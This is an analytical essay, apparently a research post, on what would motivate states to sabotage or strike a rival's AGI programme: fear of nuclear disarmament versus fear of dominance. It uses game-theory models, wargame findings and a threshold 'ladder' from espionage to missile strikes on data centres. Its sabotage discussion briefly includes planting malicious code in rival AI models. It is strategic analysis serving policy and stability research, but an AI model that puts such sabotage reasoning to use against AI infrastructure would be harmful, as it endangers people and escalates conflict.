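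Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, infers from the RAND work that explaining powerful AI to leaders could make war more likely, if the leaders who believe in it are the ones most likely to attack. Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading AGI development over hardened and redundant data centres, a precaution that doesn't depend on what leaders believe about AGI. This would make an attack less likely to succeed, whether the attacker feared disarmament or dominance.

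### Delaney's estimate of 25 per cent

Delaney considers a China that is behind in the race, and estimates how likely it is that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would work as Hendrycks and colleagues predict. The estimate has three steps:

- There is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if the United States alone developed superintelligence.
- If China expected this, there is a 60 per cent chance that it would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months.
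- If China did so, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. The first two, which concern an attack, give 42 per cent. That figure covers all the actions Delaney considers, not only missile strikes. They range from cyberattacks to hired criminals cutting cables, the assassination of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear weapons, and become much less likely in that order. An attack that caused a delay of only two months would not count, so Delaney's figures imply a chance of more than 42 per cent that China would try some form of attack.

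We cannot tell from these figures which fear matters more, because Delaney's definition of disempowerment combines the fall of the Communist Party with the loss of great-power status. To take invented numbers, suppose that leaders who expected the Party to fall would act 80 per cent of the time, and those who expected only a loss of rank 40 per cent. If the two expectations were equally common, the average would be Delaney's 60 per cent. Now suppose that a secure nuclear deterrent convinced every Chinese leader that the Party would survive, but not that China would remain a great power. The chance of an effective attack would fall by a third, from 42 to 28 per cent.

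Delaney's reasons also draw on both fears. The main argument against the first step is that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, since an attempt to disable China's arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. The main argument for the second step is that China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty, because the United States has tried to change other countries' governments before. Delaney suggests that the Americans might build their AI to refuse to help overthrow a foreign government, though they may not want to limit themselves in this way. This might reassure the Communist Party about its survival, but it would not preserve China's rank among world powers.

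Simply multiplying the three figures is also questionable. It would be correct if each figure fully accounted for the steps before it, but Delaney treats the steps as "largely independent" while noting that China would be less likely to act if it expected a strong American response. Suppose that 60 per cent of possible American governments would back down, and that China would act against 80 per cent of those but only 30 per cent of the others. China would still act 60 per cent of the time, but 80 per cent of the governments it acted against would back down. The final result would be about 34 per cent rather than 25.

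Small errors in the three estimates also matter. Lowering all three by 10 percentage points would give a result of 15 per cent, and raising them by 10 points would give 39 per cent. Mazarr's objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* would mostly lower the second estimate. He finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. This is a stronger objection to missile strikes than to cyberattacks, which Delaney says states already regard as normal.

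### Models of racing and sabotage

Game theorists have mostly studied why states would rush to build AGI, rather than why they would attack each other. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. The first to build it receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, uncontrolled AI and conflict between great powers.

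A country whose rival keeps to the normal pace can raise its own chance of winning from one half to 1 − x by accelerating. It will do this if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

When this condition holds, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and both countries accelerate. When c is larger, both can safely hold back as long as each trusts the other to do the same. If one expects the other to accelerate, it will accelerate too, because it will suffer the shared cost either way.

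In this model, the two fears affect only the size of B. The table uses invented numbers, with A at 100 and x at 0.3.

| What happens to the loser | B | Gain from accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| It soon catches up | 80 | 4 |
| Lasting subordination, with its deterrent intact | 40 | 12 |
| Subordination and loss of its deterrent | 10 | 18 |

If the shared cost is 8, fear of subordination is enough to make both countries accelerate. At 15, they accelerate only if the loser would also lose its deterrent. At 20, neither fear is enough. In this model, then, which fear drives a race depends on how dangerous leaders think haste would be.

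Abraham and colleagues also model a race that lasts for several rounds. Let p be the chance that nobody develops AGI in a given round. Let C be what each country earns in such a round if both hold back, and F what a country earns if it accelerates alone. When countries stick to one strategy throughout, holding back is stable if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

In the second row of the table, with a shared cost of 8, the term in square brackets is 4. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, holding back is stable if it yields at least 0.45 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must yield more than 4 extra per round. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when leaders think AGI is likely to arrive soon, even if the outcomes they fear are no worse than before.

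Neither version of this model lets a country attack. War appears only as one of the dangers of rushing, so the model cannot show whether a country that was losing would bomb its rival or work faster. It also assumes that both countries agree on the benefits and risks, and it combines economic, political and military gains into a single number, A.

Root does let the United States and China sabotage each other. They do so even in the economic Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, where neither gains a way to disarm the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the situation less stable. The wonder weapons could raise fear of nuclear disarmament or of dominance, depending on whether they threatened the other side's nuclear forces. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, since repetition often helps cooperation by letting players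 punish those who cheat. Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can help in their model, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and cooperating brings greater benefits in the meantime. Root also adds the growing risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which could give both countries a reason to cooperate.

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which assumes that the winner completely dominates the loser, gives each state a choice between deploying its AGI now and waiting. Deployment costs I and has a probability π of being safe. If it isn't safe, both states suffer a catastrophe that costs D. The loser receives a share S of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. A state will deploy once the prize is worth more than

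V_P = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

D is missing from this formula because a state that waits suffers the catastrophe just as much as one that deploys. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. But if the state also counts the expected catastrophe against the prize, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

V_S = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose that I is 1, D is 100, π is 80 per cent and the loser gets nothing. States will deploy for any prize above 1.25, but the prize would have to exceed 26.25 to be worth the risk. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the prize would have to exceed about 251 to be worth the risk, but states would still deploy for anything above 1.25. With D at 100, the loser's share of the prize would have to rise to about 49 per cent to close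 the gap between the two values.

This explains reckless deployment rather than attacks, because in Tan's paper a state has no way to stop its rival. If a state could stop its rival, the catastrophe would no longer cancel out. In the example, a state that lets its rival deploy faces an expected loss of 20 from the catastrophe alone. An attack with a 60 per cent chance of stopping the deployment would save it 12, before counting the sovereignty it might also keep. A larger catastrophe would give it a stronger reason to attack. The model also cannot be used to distinguish disarmament from dominance, because the losing state suffers both.

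Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, come closest to arguing from fear of disarmament alone. They address people who want the United States to race for superintelligence because it would give the winner a decisive military advantage. They argue that superintelligence can only give that advantage if it undermines nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed rival would then see the American project as a threat to its existence and might attack while it still could. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited.

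Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The project might stay secret, though its size makes this unlikely. Or the rival might think it could win, but then the race would be too close for either side to slow down for safety. Successful espionage would erase the American lead, but preventing it would give the rival more reason to attack.

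Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1 to each. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. On these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. The threshold is low because mutual restraint is worth so much more than the other outcomes, which reflects how dangerous they think a race would be.

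Katzke and Futerman say that they assume, rather than argue, that AI would give a decisive military advantage. Their reasoning is a good answer to people who want to race for that advantage, because those people make the same assumption. It doesn't show what a rival would do if its nuclear forces were safe and it was only falling far behind, but they also cite a series of games as further evidence that the losing side tends to attack.

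### What players did in games

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, teams play governments and technology companies competing to develop "radically transformative AI". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in total. Three senior facilitators recalled the games with guidance from an expert in gathering judgements. The facilitators reported that races often split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and that the losing bloc used military action to stop the winner deploying its AI.

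This is some of the most direct evidence that players who fall behind will consider an attack. It is unclear how common such attacks were, because the finding comes from recollection rather than a count. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that races "often" end this way, Katzke and Futerman say that the game "regularly" produces such conflict, and according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), governments that are behind "sometimes" turn to force. These words could describe quite different frequencies. Players also stole models or research secrets, which was among the most common events in all the games. Teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, which left no single winner to attack.

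The game's purpose may also have affected the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so players knew that the technology would be transformative. Real leaders may doubt this until very late. Players were also imperfect stand-ins for the people they represented. The facilitators noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch quickly between playing presidents of different parties. Playing a Chinese leader is presumably harder still for someone who has never worked in Chinese politics.

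The facilitators, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, explained the attacks by saying that a state that is behind will probably feel justified in attacking if no treaty protects its autonomy, because it could see the rival's AI as a threat to its existence. This explanation doesn't clearly match either fear. The facilitators came to regard agreements that guarantee each state's autonomy as critical to a good outcome, and they even became more accepting of a Chinese victory in the race, especially if such an agreement protected Western states. This suggests that players were worried about who would govern them afterwards. Players who trusted nuclear weapons to guarantee their autonomy should have worried less, but the facilitators' findings don't compare them with players who lacked that trust.

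RAND has also run hundreds of simulations, according to the web page of its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants advised the American president after learning that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said that its system had passed a threshold for AGI and asked for government support.

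The participants often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. Their views on whether AGI would give its first owner an advantage affected how seriously they considered options that might destabilise relations with China, and those who expected such an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

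Predd and colleagues therefore provide some evidence that beliefs about AGI affect how much risk people will take. They do not report how many participants favoured an attack, if any did. The participants debated how a Chinese lead would endanger American security, but the summary doesn't separate danger to America's nuclear forces from other dangers. Because every participant advised the American side, the runs provide little evidence of what a worried Chinese government would do.

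Both sets of games have weaknesses common in wargaming. According to a review of the field in War on the Rocks, wargames usually have few runs and uncontrolled variables, and most of those described as analytic lack enough control runs for comparison. Players' backgrounds also introduce biases that organisers can't easily measure. Six runs with different participants can show which arguments people use, but not how much any one argument changed the outcome.

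### An experiment that would separate the motives

Neither Gruetzemacher and colleagues' findings nor RAND's summary of Two Moonshots includes a comparison of groups that faced the same scenario but had different things to fear. An experiment could make this comparison by randomly assigning officials and military officers to groups whose briefings differed only in the consequences of a rival's success. In every briefing, the rival would be a year away from superintelligence, and the participants could do nothing, negotiate, sabotage the project covertly, or destroy its data centres with missiles. The table shows which groups would be expected to attack under each of three possible theories of what motivates them.

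| Consequences if the rival succeeds | Only disarmament fear is enough | Either fear is enough | Both fears are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrent safe, rival's power about equal | No | No | No |
| Deterrent safe, rival's power overwhelming | No | Yes | No |
| Deterrent lost, rival's power otherwise about equal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deterrent lost, rival's power overwhelming | Yes | Yes | Yes |

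The second row would be the most informative but also the hardest to write convincingly. Participants who read that the rival would have overwhelming power might assume that it would eventually find a way to destroy the deterrent. The briefing would therefore have to say that the deterrent would survive for decades, and the researchers would have to ask participants afterwards whether they had believed this. The third row has the opposite problem, because a state that could disarm its rival would also have ways to dominate it.

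Every briefing would also have to give the same odds that the rival would succeed, that each attack would work and that nuclear war would follow. Otherwise, one group might attack more often because it thought an attack was safer. The losses would have to last equally long, since people may care more about whether a loss is permanent than about what kind of loss it is. Asking participants to rate each outcome against nuclear war would help to show whether they feared disarmament in itself or only because it seemed worse than the other outcomes.

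The study would need far more people than most wargames have. If 30 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another chose to attack, researchers would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, or roughly 650 for all four groups. If the organisers of Intelligence Rising had split their 43 full-length games between two versions, they could have reliably detected only a difference of more than 40 percentage points. A written survey could reach enough people, and a smaller number of games could then show how groups reach a decision through discussion.

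A second version could test Burdette and Demelash's conclusion by telling half of the participants that their own state already had AGI. If those participants attacked more often even when their attack was no safer or more effective, they would probably be trying to keep their monopoly. If the difference disappeared once attacks were equally safe and effective, opportunity would be the better explanation. Chinese participants would be particularly valuable in both versions, though Chinese officials may be unwilling to tell researchers when they would attack an American data centre.

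## How does the motive change the trigger, the means and the chance of an attack?

If a government could not accept a rival's success in AI, its motive would affect when and how it decided to attack. This is because fear of nuclear disarmament concerns a few specific weapons, while fear of dominance concerns almost anything AI might do.

| | Disarmament fear | Dominance fear |
|---|---|---|
| What might trigger an attack | Submarine tracking, large-scale missile defence, access to launch-order systems | Rapid growth in computing capacity, automated AI research |
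| When the warning would come | Late, once the rival starts building | Early, before anyone knows what the AI will do |
| What the attacker would target | The AI programme, or the sensors and interceptors themselves | The AI programme: data centres, chips, power, models |
| What would remove the motive | A deterrent that clearly still works | A lead that the rival shares, loses or cannot exploit |

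### Triggers and red lines

A state that feared only for its deterrent could say what it would not tolerate, such as a network of sensors that tracked its submarines. Most threats of this kind would leave physical signs, but only late. Suppose a rival's AI took a year to work out how to find submarines, and the rival then took three years to build and lay the sensors. By the time the sensors were being laid, the AI's work would be finished, and bombing data centres would not remove them. The threatened state would do better to disable the sensors, many of which would lie in international waters, or to hide its submarines differently. To stop the AI from working out the method, it would have to attack years earlier, on the same vague signs that would alarm a state afraid of dominance.

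The red lines that supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) propose rely mostly on these early signs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, notes in *Refining MAIM* that the original proposal does not define its red line precisely. Hendrycks has since given an example: a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects this to take months and to be visible enough for rivals to disrupt. The proposal's appendix also lists critical capabilities, including highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

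Of these, only cyberattack might threaten nuclear forces directly. If only the threat of nuclear disarmament would make a state attack, the proposed red lines are in the wrong place. An American company could then automate all its research without provoking serious sabotage, until its rivals had reason to think the results endangered their submarines or missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the likely targets of sabotage as projects that states see as imminent threats to their survival, which would exclude many projects that would only make a rival much richer.

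Automated research is a natural warning sign for a state that fears dominance, because it could turn a small lead into a large one. Participants in discussions reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) wanted to judge strategic risk by capabilities such as automating much of research and development, rather than by scores on standard tests. By October 2026, AI coding agents had become crucial to AI engineering, and Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion. It still falls short of Hendrycks's example, because people continue to direct and check the work.

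A simple calculation shows why it is hard to say when research has become automated enough to justify an attack. Suppose that AI does a share *a* of the research in almost no time, while people do the rest at their old pace. Progress then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *a*)

If AI does half of the work, research goes twice as fast. At 80 per cent it goes five times as fast, at 90 per cent ten times and at 99 per cent a hundred times. A government watching from outside would see years of modest change, then an enormous acceleration as AI took over the last few tasks. Attacking at 50 per cent would look like a wild overreaction, but waiting until 99 per cent might be too late. Shortages of computing power for experiments would make the acceleration less extreme, but would not create an obvious threshold for attacking.

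The United States could avoid provoking an attack through what Delaney describes as "salami-slicing", slowly adding computing capacity and lengthening its training runs so that China never sees a sudden change that calls for action. Delaney also argues that China might still deter the United States with vague threats. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably intrude more often if it knew that no country ever would. The comparison is imperfect because Russia can tell when its aircraft have crossed a border, while a state developing AI may have no line that clear.

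Progress may also be uneven. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, calls AI "spiky", meaning it advances quickly at some tasks and slowly at others. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that superintelligence will emerge from a thousand small steps, so no single moment will let one state impose its will on the rest. Uneven progress is more reassuring about dominance than about disarmament. A country that led in only a few fields would struggle to dominate a great power, but one of those fields might be submarine detection, which could expose a rival's nuclear-armed submarines. Mazarr thinks the danger of disarming superweapons is not so great, and most of the evidence supports this, but uneven progress is not a reason to rule them out.

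### The ladder of sabotage

Under MAIM, a worried state would begin with espionage, go on to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and finally fire missiles at data centres or their power supply. Each step would show how seriously the attacker took the threat, and Delaney thinks escalating gradually would leave time to negotiate before an all-out war. Delaney's own list of steps ends with nuclear weapons.

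The threshold rule from the discussion of preventive war gives a rough idea of how far each fear might push a state up this ladder. The table reuses the earlier invented figures for covert sabotage and a missile strike, and adds others. It again counts nuclear war as a loss of 100, and assumes the rival is certain to succeed if left alone. Espionage succeeds if the state steals enough to keep up.

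| Step | Direct cost | Added risk of nuclear war | Chance of success | Beats doing nothing if the loss exceeds | Beats every milder step if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 0.5 | 0% | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| Covert sabotage | 1 | 1% | 20% | 10 | 15 |
| Open cyberattack | 3 | 5% | 40% | 20 | 30 |
| Missile strike | 5 | 20% | 60% | 42 | 85 |
| Nuclear strike | 20 | 80% | 90% | 111 | 250 |

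A missile strike is better than doing nothing if it prevents a loss of more than 42. But an open cyberattack is better than a missile strike until the loss exceeds 85, because it achieves two-thirds as much with a third of the expected harm to the attacker. In the earlier example, lasting subordination was a loss of 80 and permanent loss of the deterrent a loss of 100. On these figures, a state that feared dominance would stop at cyberattacks, while one that feared permanent disarmament would use missiles. The two losses are close enough that slightly different numbers would lead both states to the same choice. The more reliable result is that having milder options greatly increases the loss needed to justify missiles. Using nuclear weapons would make sense only to leaders who expected something far worse than nuclear war if they held back.

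Leaders also need time to escalate step by step. If it took six months to try each step and see whether it had worked, a state would spend a year and a half on espionage, covert sabotage and cyberattacks before it turned to missiles. A government that expected its rival's economy to overtake it over a decade would have time for this. A government that expected to lose its deterrent within nine months could try one mild step at most, and if that failed, it would have warned its rival. Fear of imminent disarmament is therefore more likely to make a state begin with a severe attack. AI might also lead states to skip steps unintentionally. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that AI-assisted hostile acts short of open war could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual stages in between.

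The motive also affects the choice of target. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations, the models themselves and the people who build or finance them. A state that feared economic dominance would have to damage enough of these to slow the whole industry, while one that feared for its deterrent might need only to make its rival's armed forces distrust their AI. Delaney notes that China might plant malicious code in American models, or just claim that it had, which could discourage the United States from using them for sensitive work. Generals would probably not attempt a disarming strike with software that might be compromised, but a bank or a drug company might accept the risk.

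In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader who defends MAIM counts stealing a model as another form of attack, because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Theft would also do much less damage than the alternatives. It suits a state that fears dominance and can run the stolen model on its own chips. It might help a state that fears disarmament find countermeasures, but it would not remove sensors or interceptors the rival had already built.

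The victim of a covert attack may blame the wrong country, a risk that the table leaves out. Wildeford and Delaney point out that advanced AI could imitate another state's coding style and methods. If Russian agents damaged an American data centre and Washington blamed Beijing, China could face retaliation for an attack it knew nothing about. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may also have limited effects, so an attacker cannot count on both secrecy and success.

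### Who would attack

China is the usual example of a close competitor, and as a fast follower it would have little need to attack. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could effectively control and use AGI that a private laboratory had built. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. A government with that view would be abandoning a strategy that seemed to be working if it attacked early.

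China could become more likely to attack if it stopped expecting to catch up. Delaney notes that a shortage of computing power might leave China uncompetitive even if it had the same models as the United States. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not been racing consistently. Tighter controls would slow China down, but they would also weaken its hope of catching up, which is its main reason to wait. A close competitor is therefore most likely to attack when it has just lost hope of staying close, and this could happen while its nuclear forces were still safe.

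Russia is in a different position because it has a vast nuclear arsenal and little prospect of leading in AI. Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading project, since it cannot otherwise compete. It would also have less to lose if its victim retaliated in kind. Mueller compares such an exchange to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen in chess, a trade that a state losing the race might gladly make.

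Dominance fear would less clearly be the stronger motive for Russia. Its economy is already far smaller than America's or China's, so falling further behind would change its position less than it would change China's. But its arsenal is the main reason stronger states treat it as an equal. A nuclear power that is weak in other ways should therefore be especially sensitive to anything that threatens its deterrent. This applies even more to North Korea, whose small arsenal would be easier to disarm. North Korea's mildest options are also poor, because it could not run the best models even if it stole them.

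RAND's analysts think a state guarding an AGI monopoly is the more likely attacker, and such a state would act mainly from fear of dominance. It could probably rely on covert means for longer than other states, since its own AI would help it break into a rival's systems and detect attempts to break into its own. But it would also have thousands of data centres, factories and power lines that a nuclear power could strike in retaliation.

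A state without nuclear weapons has no deterrent of its own to lose, but it could still fear dominance or fear that nobody would control the AI. If it relied on a nuclear ally, it could also fear that a rival's AI would disarm that ally, as Japan might if China learned to track American submarines. It would have strong reasons not to attack a nuclear power openly, because that power could destroy it without fear of nuclear retaliation. Ukraine struck Russian bombers only when it was already fighting for its survival. In peacetime, a non-nuclear state would more plausibly use covert sabotage or economic pressure. The Netherlands, for example, has the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and could do more damage by withholding those machines than by hacking a laboratory.

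### Reasons for doubt

Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks what made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and retaliation will almost certainly get through. With AI, nobody can be sure which development calls for a response, how advanced a secret project is, who carried out an act of sabotage or whether sabotage will work. Governments also regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. For MAIM to work as intended, they would have to see some training runs as acts of war.

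The threat of retaliation is a strong reason to expect states to hold back from the most escalatory attacks. Data centres are closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so Delaney warns that the victim might see an attack on them as more aggressive than the attacker intended. The victim might also have publicly promised a severe response. A state that feared disarmament would face the added risk of provoking a nuclear opponent when it trusted its own deterrent least.

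Success is also uncertain. A company whose data centre has been destroyed still has its researchers, and probably copies of its models elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney note that companies could move training to other sites, spread it across several, or put it underground. Delaney argues, however, that computing power is still highly centralised, and that protecting it would take time and money, which might let a rival catch up. That delay could be enough for a state that feared dominance and expected to close the gap. It would help a state that feared disarmament only if the state used the time to protect its forces.

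These weaknesses make deliberate attacks less likely, but they could increase the risk of mistaken ones. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that if each side threatened to attack at some undefined moment of danger, both would watch each other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Threats meant to slow the race could also give each side a reason to hurry, since a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to prevent the attack.

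### When an intelligence explosion is evident

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues warn that a country racing to build AGI might be overtaken, provoke a war or lose control of what it builds. They share many of the doubts about preventive war and are unsure whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. But they think a state would be especially likely to risk attacking if the rival's leading AIs were evidently going through an intelligence explosion.

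An obvious intelligence explosion would answer some of the doubts. Leaders could no longer dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would have a reason to act at once instead of waiting for better evidence. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers gave at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Leaders who saw AI reach that level might take the predicted acceleration more seriously.

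The figures in the ladder table suggest how far this might push them. Suppose leaders see a 20 per cent chance of lasting subordination, which they count as a loss of 80. Their expected loss is 16, just enough to make covert sabotage the best choice. If an intelligence explosion raises the chance to 80 per cent, the expected loss rises to 64 and an open cyberattack becomes the best choice. Even certain subordination would not quite justify missiles. But if the leaders also became 90 per cent sure they would permanently lose their deterrent, a loss of 100, the expected loss would be 90, enough to justify a missile strike.

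An intelligence explosion is direct evidence that a rival's research has sped up, but only indirect evidence of a disarming weapon. A state that would fight only to protect its nuclear deterrent might therefore wait to see whether its rival began to build sensors and interceptors. Rendall and colleagues' argument is strongest if fear of dominance is enough to motivate an attack, or if leaders assume a superintelligence would soon find a way to disarm them.

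The intelligence explosion would also have to be visible from outside. Delaney expects one to last for months or years, long enough for China to notice, but adds that a sudden breakthrough could surprise China. The leading state would have strong reasons to hide the evidence and protect its data centres. By the time an explosion was obvious enough to convince a foreign government, it might have gone too far for sabotage to stop, especially if copies of the best models were already running in many places.

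The motive also affects how often a state has a reason to attack. Suppose the losing side would be convinced it faced lasting subordination in three of every ten possible AI races, and would also fear for its nuclear deterrent in one of those three. If fear of dominance is enough to motivate an attack, a state would have a motive three times as often as it would if only fear of disarmament were enough. Most of the additional attacks would probably be covert or digital, because fear of dominance is a weaker justification for missile strikes.

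### If Taiwan is already at war

The strongest deterrent to a missile strike is that it would start a war between nuclear powers, and a war over Taiwan would remove much of that deterrent. Delaney says that attacks on American soil to damage AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the two sides were already fighting over the island. Mueller adds that in such a war either side might threaten or attack its opponent's AI sector to put pressure on the opponent or to weaken its economy and armed forces. Either government could have these motives without fearing superintelligence.

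The threshold rule counts only the part of the nuclear risk that the attack adds. Suppose the war has already created most of that risk, so that a missile strike on data centres adds 5 per cent instead of 20, and the direct losses from the strike fall from 5 to 2. The strike is then better than doing nothing if it prevents a loss of more than about 12, instead of 42, so a fairly mild fear of dominance would be enough to justify it. However, the United States and China might both try to confine the war to the area around Taiwan, and a missile that landed in California or Guizhou could end that restraint. The strike would then add more nuclear risk than it would in peacetime.

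*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* asks whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets if armed forces used their AI for fighting or for important logistical support. A government could more easily justify attacking them during a war, because it could point to what the AI was doing at the time, as Iran did when it struck Amazon's data centres, rather than to what the AI might do in future.

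Taiwan also matters because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would increase the chance of a crisis there turning into war. A blockade that cut off these chips would slow American AI development without an attack on American territory. It would also hurt China, which uses many of them, so it would appeal most to a Chinese government that expected to lose the race anyway. If the blockade led to war, historians would probably attribute it to Taiwan, even if fear of American AI had affected the timing.

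### Remedies and the fears they address

Mueller groups the ways to avert attacks on AI projects into three approaches. "Protect and preempt" makes an attack less likely to succeed, "threaten and respond" makes it more harmful to the attacker, and "reassure and reward" makes peace more attractive. The table sorts measures from these approaches, and a few related proposals, by the rival's fears.

| Measure by the leading state | Rival's disarmament fear | Rival's dominance fear |
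|---|---|---|
| Harden and disperse data centres | Not eased | Perhaps worse, because the rival loses the option of sabotage |
| Threaten retaliation | Perhaps worse, if the threat involves new weapons | Not eased |
| Limit submarine tracking and missile defence | Eased | Not eased |
| Promise never to threaten the rival's survival | Partly eased | Eased only for the worst outcomes |
| Share AI technology or its profits | Eased if it helps the rival protect its forces | Eased, unless it makes the rival dependent |

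Protection includes thicker walls, concealment, spare capacity and active defence. Its costs come early, and an attacker can look for whatever the defender has left exposed. Mueller also counts preventive attacks on the enemy's offensive weapons as protection. These could be disastrous if the weapons were part of a nuclear deterrent, because they would carry out the disarmament the other side fears.

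Hardening AI sites might provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. A state has a reason to wait if it expects to still be able to sabotage its rival next year, but it may decide to act while it can if it sees the data centres moving underground. The danger is greatest if the defender hardens its sites quickly and late, when its rival is already afraid. Some supporters of MAIM therefore want to keep AI projects vulnerable. Delaney lists measures for people who share that view, such as building data centres far from important military and civilian sites and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity. A rival that could always interfere would have less reason to fear dominance. But criminals and smaller states could interfere too, and a company may not want to leave a very expensive data centre exposed to reassure a foreign government.

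Threats of retaliation work best against large attacks whose origin is obvious. For lesser attacks, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for an American deterrence strategy with a detailed and mostly secret policy for officials and a shorter, vaguer public statement. The United States would commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state stole its models or attacked its AI infrastructure. Such threats are more believable than a threat of nuclear war. But if they stopped theft, a rival would lose its mildest way to keep up and might have more reason for sabotage.

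*The AGI Rideout Strategy*, by Frelinger and Mueller, draws on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they evolved. It would not try to win the AI race or slow it down. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes and to keep as many options open as possible.

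This strategy mainly eases the fears of the state that adopts it. If the United States could cope with whatever weapons Chinese AI produced, it would have less reason to attack a Chinese project. China would gain something too, because the United States might race less hard if it did not expect whoever reached AGI first to win everything. But the strategy does not limit American growth, so China's fear of economic dominance would remain. The countermeasures could also alarm China. A better missile defence, for example, might protect American cities from new Chinese weapons but also threaten China's ability to retaliate.

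Rendall and colleagues report a similar proposal for states to steer AI towards technologies that favour the defender. This seems sensible for software security and protection against disease. Missile defence is an exception, because it raises a rival's fear of disarmament. Quieter submarines and better decoys would be wiser, since they protect a state's own deterrent without weakening anyone else's.

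Mazarr offers "Resilient Equilibrium" as an alternative to MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would improve its intelligence, keep up in AI and make its whole society more resilient. Mazarr does not expect promises alone to be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. Keeping up in AI is the measure that most directly addresses the fear of dominance. But if both countries invest heavily to avoid falling behind, each may see the other's precaution as an attempt to get ahead.

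Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable. Leaders may change their minds or lose office, and a penalty large enough to deter the United States from breaking a promise today may seem small once AI has made the country vastly richer. If breaking the promise would damage its reputation by 10 units, but using its advantage to subdue China would gain it 50, China should not rely on the promise, however sincere the president who made it. One answer is what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, which would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to threaten another country's survival. They think credible restraint would be difficult but perhaps achievable, even if the United States were certain to be the only country to gain the new capabilities.

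Partial restraint can be enough to prevent an attack. In the earlier example, a missile strike to avoid a loss of 80 was better than doing nothing if the rival had more than a 52 per cent chance of success. If promises, inspections and legal limits together lowered the leaders' estimate of that chance from 60 to 45 per cent, the strike would no longer be worthwhile. If the adversary expects to catch up, the promises might have to last only until it does.

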